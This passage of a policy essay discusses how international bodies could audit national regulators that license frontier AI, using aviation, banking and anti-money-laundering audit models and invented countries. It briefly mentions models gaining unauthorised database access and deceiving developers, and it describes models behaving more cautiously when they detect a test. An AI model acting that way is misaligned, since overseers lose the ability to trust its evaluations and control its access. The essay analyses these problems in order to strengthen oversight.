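California's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves gaps. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. Ziosi points out that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer, such a break-in would probably not count. An auditor who only counted reports might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

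International work has not set a level of risk at which a regulator must refuse a licence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists several efforts. Developers made joint safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. A network of national AI institutes has tested models together and published points of agreement on automated testing. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization.

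States could follow the example of the IMO's III Code, which leaves the technical rules for ships to the treaties. They could first agree on what an AI regulator must be able to do, such as test models itself and stop a dangerous release, and negotiate the technical limits later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The same reasoning favours starting with the regulator's abilities. But an auditor using such a standard could only confirm that a regulator applies its tests, not that the tests are strict enough.

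### Scoring countries from public documents

The World Internet Conference also tried to measure how well 24 countries are prepared to govern frontier AI. Its researchers used public sources, mainly laws, official announcements and institutions' websites, up to 31 August 2026. They answered a long list of yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers, from S (the best) to D, on each of 22 indicators. They did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

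A country in tier S or A has what the report calls "relatively stable arrangements". The results for the indicators closest to licensing are:

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Resources and capacity to implement policy | 7 |
| Incident reporting | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

As in aviation, countries do better at adopting rules than at activities that need staff and enforcement. The researchers tried to allow for this by requiring, for some of the higher tiers, records showing that countries had implemented their rules.

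Their method can still overrate a country. Suppose Northland, the invented country with good laws and weak enforcement, makes developers file a form before they deploy a frontier model. It has the legal power to suspend an AI system, and in 2025 it used that power against a chatbot that had leaked customers' addresses. Northland would get tier A on deployment controls for these three facts, even if it had never tested a frontier model.

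Southland, the country whose laws look weaker than its practice, tests every frontier model thoroughly. When its examiners find a fault, the developer fixes it before release, so Southland has never had to suspend anything. It cannot get above tier B because it has no suspension or similar measure on record.

A "yes" to the question about deployment can also mean approval, licensing or filing, so it does not show whether a regulator can refuse permission. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. They would miss a secret testing programme, and a government that publishes a lot will tend to look better prepared than one that publishes little.

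Desk scoring is still useful for finding missing laws and deciding where to send auditors first. It costs little, and researchers could repeat it every few months. But it should not replace a visit, and AI auditors would have good reason to follow ICAO, which gives no score based on documents alone.

### Sixteen questions for an AI regulator

ICAO's eight critical elements transfer to AI licensing fairly easily because they describe a regulator's work, not aircraft. The table gives two sample questions for each element. The evidence behind each answer matters more than the wording of the question, since a regulator can answer "yes" to almost any question about its own procedures.

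| Element | Sample question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law | Can the regulator stop a training run as well as a release? | The statute, and any order the regulator has issued |
| | Does a developer need a licence for a model that only its own staff use? | The legal definitions, and a licence for an unreleased model |
| 2. Regulations | Do the rules say which test results lead to refusal? | Written criteria, and a decision that applied them |
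| | Has the regulator reviewed the licensing threshold in the past year? | A dated review with data on models just below the threshold |
| 3. Authority and resources | Can the regulator test models without borrowing the developer's computers? | Budget, computing contracts and usage records |
| | Does it have enough examiners for its busiest month? | Staffing records set against the dates of applications |
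| 4. Qualified staff | Can examiners find a dangerous capability that auditors know is there? | A blind exercise with a specially prepared model |
| | Do examiners have financial ties to developers? | Declarations of interest, and rules on changing jobs |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Do examiners have a written method for each main risk? | The method, and notes from a recent test that followed it |
| | Can the regulator keep a developer's secrets? | The results of an attempted break-in by hired security experts |
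| 6. Licensing | Does the regulator finish its tests before it issues a licence? | Dates in the test records, and a repeated safety test |
| | Does it refuse when the evidence of safety is too weak? | A refused or postponed licence, with reasons |
| 7. Surveillance | Does it retest a model after a major update? | A list of updates set against a list of tests |
| | Does it inspect developers without warning? | Inspection reports, and an inspection that auditors attend |
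| 8. Resolution of problems | Do developers fix faults by the date the regulator sets? | A follow-up test |
| | Can the regulator take a model offline? | A suspension order and records showing that access ended, or a drill |

A refused licence is strong evidence that a regulator takes its criteria seriously. A lack of refusals doesn't show that it is lax, because a country with one careful developer may never receive an application that deserves refusal. In that case, the auditors could submit an invented application with a serious flaw, such as a safety report missing half the required tests, and see whether the regulator notices.

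The auditors would choose a licensed model and repeat part of the regulator's safety test on the same version. The results will not match exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the regulator recorded five dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts, chance could easily explain the auditors getting eight, but it could not explain 70. The auditors should agree in advance on how large a difference would count as a finding.

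Auditors need to compare staffing records with the workload in the busiest months, as well as with the annual average. Suppose that a full test takes four examiners one month and that developers submit nine models a year. Three full-time examiners could do those 36 months of work if the applications arrived evenly. But if three developers submit models in the same month, the regulator needs 12 examiners at once. With only three, it would have to miss its deadline or skip most of the tests.

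New York provides an example of an oversight office's early staffing record. In September 2026 the governor announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office, a little over three months before enforcement was due to begin (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). An auditor could not fail the office on the date of its first hire alone, because staff elsewhere in the state government may share the work. The auditor would ask who will read the quarterly risk assessments and whether that person could judge their quality.

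### Two states that both score 80%

Suppose auditors put 100 such questions to Northland and Southland. Each country has one frontier developer, and each fails 20 questions.

Southland's failures are spread across different areas. For example, its inspectors' manual is out of date, two training records are missing, and it published its annual report late. All of Northland's failures concern the testing of its developer's models. Its rules let the regulator accept the developer's own test results, although the shared standard requires the regulator to run the tests itself. The regulator has never repeated a test, attended one or retested a model after an update.

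On ICAO's formula, both regulators score 80 ÷ 100 = 80%, so someone who saw only the totals would think them equally good. A breakdown by element would give some warning. If 15 questions concern licensing, and Northland fails 12 of them and Southland fails three, Northland scores 20% for that element and Southland scores 80%.

A Basel-style assessor would ask how much difference the deviations make. Suppose the shared standard allows a licence only if a model gives dangerous help in no more than 10 of 1,000 test attempts. Northland's developer reported five. The auditors run the test as the standard prescribes and get 70, so the regulator should have refused the licence. Because this deviation is material and affects the country's entire frontier industry, Northland would probably be graded non-compliant. In Southland, the auditors get six instead of the recorded five, so the licence was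 justified and the country would be graded compliant or largely compliant.

This depends on Northland having written its leniency into its rules, since the Basel method does not cover supervision.

A FATF-style assessor would ask whether the regulator keeps dangerous models off the market, and would expect the country to prove it. Southland has test records and can show that its examiners made the developer fix several faults, so its rating might be substantial. Northland can show only that it received the developer's reports. Its rating would be low, because its one developer accounts for nearly all the risk and good work elsewhere by the regulator could not make up for the lack of evidence.

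An alarm like ICAO's significant safety concern (SSC) is only for immediate dangers. Northland's model fails the standard and is already in use, so the auditors should raise the alarm. They have no reason to do so in Southland.

So far, Northland does worse on all three tests. The tests would no longer give the same result if the auditors repeated Northland's test and got five dangerous answers, as the developer reported. In that case, the developer was honest, but the regulator had no way of knowing that.

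| Test | Southland | Northland, unsafe model | Northland, safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO-style score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Basel-style materiality | Not material | Material | Not material yet, but could become so |
| FATF-style effectiveness | Substantial | Low | Low |
| SSC-style alarm | No | Yes | No |

If the model is safe, Northland's problem is minor by the Basel test and fundamental by the FATF test. The FATF's verdict is more useful for AI licensing, because the developer will soon have a new model and may be less honest or less lucky with it. But that verdict also depends more on the assessors' judgment. An audit could reduce the problem by publishing the score alongside a separate verdict on how well the regulator tests each frontier developer.

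The scattered failures in Southland may not be harmless either. If one is that nobody checks how the developer protects its model from theft, that failure could matter more than the other 19 together. The auditors would have to judge the likely effect of each failure before calling the pattern reassuring.

ICAO's timetable for an SSC, which runs to weeks or months, is too slow for AI, because a regulator would need to restrict a dangerous model within hours or days. The auditors should also think carefully before announcing the details, since criminals would learn from a public warning which model gives good advice on biological weapons.

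### Models change faster than audits recur

At their planned or recent pace, the FATF, IMO and ICAO take between six and about 16 years to audit every member once. If a developer releases a major model every four months, it will release 18 in six years. By the second audit, every model from the first would be obsolete, and probably many of the test methods too.

This matters less for some parts of an audit than for others. A regulator's legal powers, independence and way of handling refusals can stay the same through several generations of models, but its technical skill can disappear in a month if three good examiners leave. The auditors could therefore check the law every few years, and staffing and recent test files at least once a year. They could also make an extra visit after events such as the loss of the regulator's chief examiner or a developer's announcement that a model has crossed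 one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

Auditing a regulator every six years would seem infrequent compared with what the American laws require of companies. California requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, and Illinois will require annual audits.

### A shortage of auditors

Few people can test a frontier model, and developers want to hire them too. Illinois will require auditors to have proven competence in frontier model safety, and will bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. California's legislature has passed a bill to build up a supply of qualified independent assessors, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and judged that fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for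 adversarial testing and safety audits. Its report links this to the need for specialist teams and sustained investment.

Specialists also change employers often. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to the California agency that receives developers' incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an international audit body would have to deal with similar ones. If it barred everyone who had recently worked for a developer, it might have few people left who understood the tests. It could instead keep people away from their former employers' files and make them wait before joining a company whose regulator they had audited.

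Most of the audit work does not require expertise in testing AI models, which is rare. An experienced auditor from aviation or banking could check a budget, compare the date of a licence with the date of a test, or find out whether inspections take place. A team of eight might need only two or three people who can test models.

### Models that only the developer uses

A licence to release a model does not cover the months before release. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and releases it in June. In those five months, its staff may use the model to write software or design its successor, and someone could steal it. If the law regulates only releases, the regulator may not know until June that the model exists.

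California's law partly covers this period. Its definition of "deploy" excludes internal use, so developers don't have to publish a report on a model until they release it. But large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. Ziosi warns that California will also have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would happen inside a company before the public saw anything.

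Some proposals would make developers evaluate internal models before using them to build new ones. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) calls this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough. An auditor would have the same difficulty, because an audit finding requires a criterion. Trager and colleagues propose requiring a licence before training, which would at least ensure that the regulator knows about the model. Auditors could then pick an unreleased model from the developer's training records and ask to see its licence.

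### Good behaviour during the test

A developer that knows when the regulator will test its model might submit a version with stronger safeguards than the one it sells, or weaken the safeguards after receiving the licence because customers complain about refusals. Some models may also behave more cautiously when a question looks like part of a test, even if the developer did not intend it.

The regulator can make this harder by keeping a digital fingerprint of the version it tested and checking that the developer is running the same one. It can also buy access through ordinary customer accounts and mix its test questions with everyday requests. If the tested version gives dangerous help in five of 1,000 attempts and the version on sale does so in 70, then 100 disguised attempts will produce an average of seven dangerous answers from the version on sale, compared with 0.5 from the tested version.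 That difference is large enough to justify a full investigation.

Auditors would check whether the regulator does this, and could do some of it themselves. The regulator may also prepare for its own audit, as Thailand's aviation authority did for ICAO's. An AI regulator could go further by testing one model with unusual care because it expects the auditors to ask for that model's file, so the auditors should choose the files after they arrive.

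### Few enough states for annual audits

An AI audit body could start with far fewer states than ICAO covers, because only a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China, have companies that train models near the frontier.

Suppose there are five such states and a team of eight visits each of them for two weeks every year. The visits take 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 weeks of staff time. If preparation and report writing take three times as long as the visits, the total is 320 weeks, or the work of about seven full-time staff. ICAO has recently done 12 full audits a year, which would be enough to audit each of the five states twice a year.

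The audit body could even station auditors permanently with each regulator. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors who work at power plants all year, although they inspect companies, not a government. Stationing two auditors in each of five countries would require ten people. They could watch safety tests as they happened and would notice within days if the examiners began to resign. This would solve most of the timing problem and some of the problem of staged good behaviour.

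After a few years in the same office, residents may come to see their hosts as colleagues and give them the benefit of the doubt, so the audit body would need to rotate its residents. Governments would also be more reluctant to admit a permanent foreign observer, especially one from a rival country, than a team that leaves after two weeks.

The other states, where no company trains frontier models, would need much less auditing. Auditors could mostly rely on documents and check once a year whether anyone has imported large numbers of chips or is building a data centre big enough to train such models.
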